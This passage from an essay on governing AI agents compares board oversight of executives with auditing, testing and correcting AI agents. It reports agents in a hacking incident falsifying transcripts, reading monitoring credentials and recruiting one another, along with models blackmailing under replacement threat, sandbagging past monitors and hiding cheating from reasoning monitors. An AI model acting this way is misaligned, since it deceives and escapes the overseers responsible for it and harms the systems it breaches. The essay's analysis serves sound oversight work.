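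Wijk and colleagues had AI do most of the reading. Over six days they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mainly to have GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise the transcripts. Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. A board would have a similar problem if it asked the finance chief's deputy to summarise the evidence against the finance chief.

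Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, though they might have missed subtler ones. The Federal Reserve's newer members became more cautious once they knew that transcripts would be published. But these agents expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts, and many responded by looking for ways to change them.

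At WorldCom, Gene Morse kept copies of his evidence in case someone destroyed the originals. A company that uses AI agents should likewise store its logs where the agents can't write to them. It also shouldn't assume that its security systems are out of the agents' reach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

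OpenAI has since added automatic monitoring whenever customers have Astra use software tools, so that a second system reads the record as it grows. The pump company wouldn't need such fast monitoring for the foundry. Two people from the finance team could spend a week reading the log before the May meeting.

### Testing a copy

As with the purchasing system's choice of sand, the company could rerun the agent's decision with one fact changed, if it has kept the inputs and the developer still offers the same version of the agent. Its auditors could give a copy of the agent the inputs it had in March, 200 times with the banker's email and 200 times without it.

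Suppose the agent recommends buying the foundry in 180 of the runs with the email and in 60 of the runs without it. The email then raised the chance of a recommendation from 30 to 90 per cent, an increase of 60 percentage points, give or take about 8. The directors would know that the decision depended heavily on an unchecked rumour, whatever the paper said about savings. They could run the test again with a note in the files saying that the board dislikes acquisitions. If the agent stopped recommending the purchase although the foundry was as good a business as before, it was probably writing what it expected the directors to approve.

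The directors learn from this evidence how the agent tends to behave in this situation, which matters more for judging its next proposal than what happened on one day in March.

Tests of this kind are informative only if the agent behaves in them as it does at work. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

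Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) suggests that recognising a test can make a large difference to a model's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of email at an invented company, where the models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many tried to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. Whatever led the model to its conclusion might also have influenced what it did, so the gap may overstate the effect of recognising a test. The researchers also contrived the scenario to leave the model few other options.

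A model might also deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected by its monitors when researchers pushed it to. OpenAI's overview contains no evidence that Astra does this of its own accord.

Unlike a laboratory, the pump company can replay real files instead of inventing a scenario, which should make the test harder to recognise. But it has to stop the copy from sending real emails or signing anything, and a capable agent may notice these restrictions.

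The number of tests matters too. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of cases would still get through 300 tests without making one about 5 per cent of the time. A clean result in 300 tests is therefore reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. But at 5,000 quotes a day, 1 per cent is 50 bad quotes. For a decision the company makes once every few years, the same result would be very reassuring, as long as the test cases resembled the real one.

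An auditor also needs permission to use the copy. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

### Auditing the company that builds it

The pump company can test what the agent does, but it can't see how the developer trained the agent or stop the developer from changing it. For both, it depends on the developer's executives and whoever oversees them. These executives are people with salaries and reputations to lose, so the ordinary mechanisms apply to them, with the usual weaknesses. An audit of the developer can't replace a test of the agent, because even a careful developer can release a faulty one. Nor does a good test result show that a careless developer's agent will still work after the next update.

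Jonas Schuett argues for internal audit in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). He says that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and that the developer's board may misjudge the risk if it hears only from management. Internal auditors who report to the board could find weak practices, correct the board's view of the risk and give employees someone to take their concerns to. He accepts that they would slow the company down, that management might capture them, and that they would help only if they were good enough to recognise a bad practice. The warnings OpenAI received in May and June 2026 seem like something such auditors could have followed up, though an annual audit plan would have been too slow.

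Auditors also need a clear criterion, such as the foundry's "Nobody may ship an untested housing." Campos and colleagues want AI developers to begin by stating how much risk they will tolerate, for example no more than a 10 per cent chance per year that a model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses measurable signs of danger and decides in advance which safeguards must be in place when a model reaches each one. An auditor could check whether the developer had followed those rules. When Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025, no developer had explicitly set its tolerance in this way. The American aviation regulator, by contrast, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

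The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, divides the work among four roles:

- oversight of how the company handles severe risks, for instance by a committee of the board;
- ownership of those risks, by senior managers;
- support and monitoring, for instance by a chief risk officer;
- assurance that the arrangements work, for instance by a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

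Apart from the board's role, this is close to the Three Lines Model that the pump company's own auditors use.

The United States has chosen a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the accord's four layers. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the outside reviewer and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

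On 3 December the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates with the government, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to put minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January.

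The companies are to develop the standards together, and the auditors may start work before those standards exist. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could each receive a clean report after very different examinations. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, but they work to accounting rules that their clients didn't write, and a regulator can fine them, as Germany's fined EY over Wirecard. The accord does at least send the auditor's findings to directors, and an executive can't simply tell directors to ignore them.

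The Hugging Face investigation is an example of what an outside examination can achieve before any of this exists. METR and Redwood took no payment. But OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove information that wasn't public, although the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their brief did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or whether the planned remedies would work.

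The outside reviewers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining about 285 transcripts that the company had selected. OpenAI then invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search, and they substantially revised their report. An auditor who finished after the first visit would have based their conclusions on a sample chosen by the company being audited.

METR wants future investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies deal with the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

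### What developers publish

The pump company's directors will probably never meet the agent's developer, so most of what they know about it will come from public documents. The main one is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what risks it found.

AI developers can be surprisingly frank in their system cards. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Few companies disclose at launch that a new product is harder to supervise than the old one, and British companies that explain their departures from the governance code are often much vaguer.

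Still, the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to report, and no auditor has to certify the card the way one certifies a company's accounts. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety information about new models and forbids materially false statements about serious risks. The law makes it riskier to lie in a card, but not to leave out a test that isn't required. The card also describes the model in general, so the directors have to find out for themselves whether the agent is good at valuing foundries.

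Incidents are harder to disclose well, because the developer may not know what happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. On 20 July OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face, and made it public the next day. That is quick by corporate standards. But the agents had been exchanging messages since May, and although an internal team had noticed, the public didn't learn about the messages until August.

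The victim went public before the company responsible knew what it had done. Outsiders also exposed many of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. One disclosure may have prompted other companies to search their records, or made it easier for them to admit what they had found. There is an estimate of how much corporate fraud remains undiscovered, but nobody seems to have one for incidents like these.

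### Correction without punishment

When an AI agent does something wrong, the people responsible for it can retrain it, restrict what it may do, or withdraw it. All three can prevent a repetition, but it is much more doubtful that they also deter wrongdoing the way the threat of dismissal deters an executive.

OpenAI told the agents in its test to use one particular method and warned that using any other would count as a failure. Many cheated despite this penalty and put enormous effort into making their results look legitimate. In the formula for deterring false reports, a penalty works only if an audit is likely to find the falsehood, and these agents tried to make that less likely.

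Some agents also risked failing their own task to give the others information. Agents acting as recruiters looked for agents with little time left, and told at least one that it had nothing to lose because it had already missed its chance to pass. An executive about to retire is hard to deter for the same reason. A penalty aimed at one agent has even less effect if that agent will give up its own result to help a thousand others.

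Retraining is more like education than punishment, and one correction can reach every copy of the model, an advantage no company has with its staff. But in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning trace showed that it intended to cheat. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating much as before but stopped mentioning it in the trace. A board does something similar if it punishes managers for reporting bad news.

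Restrictions are easier to impose on an agent than on a CEO. The pump company could let its agent recommend purchases but not contact sellers, or let it spend up to 50,000 euros without approval. A CEO would take such limits as a sign that the board had lost confidence in her, and might resign. The directors could loosen the agent's limits gradually as its record grew, and tighten them after each update.

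Withdrawing a model is the closest equivalent to dismissing an executive. Suppose a developer cancels a new model's release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The cancellation would not by itself make the next model more careful, but the developer would lose revenue from a new product, and its leaders can respond to that loss. Kolt's doubts about penalties for AI agents therefore don't extend to penalties for their developers.

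Making a model expect to be withdrawn might even be unwise. The models in Anthropic's fictional company tried blackmail after learning that an executive planned to replace them. A CEO who fears dismissal may also act desperately, but she knows she could go to prison, which is worse than losing her job.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but found they couldn't run the company without him after 700 of his colleagues threatened to resign. An AI agent can't organize that kind of support, but it can become just as hard to remove if the company has let its buyers go and nobody remembers how to order supplies. The developer might also withdraw the agent, perhaps because of a fault at another customer, and every company using it would lose it on the same day. To test whether the pump company could manage without the agent, its directors could have the remaining buyers do the purchasing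 themselves for one week a year and count the late orders.
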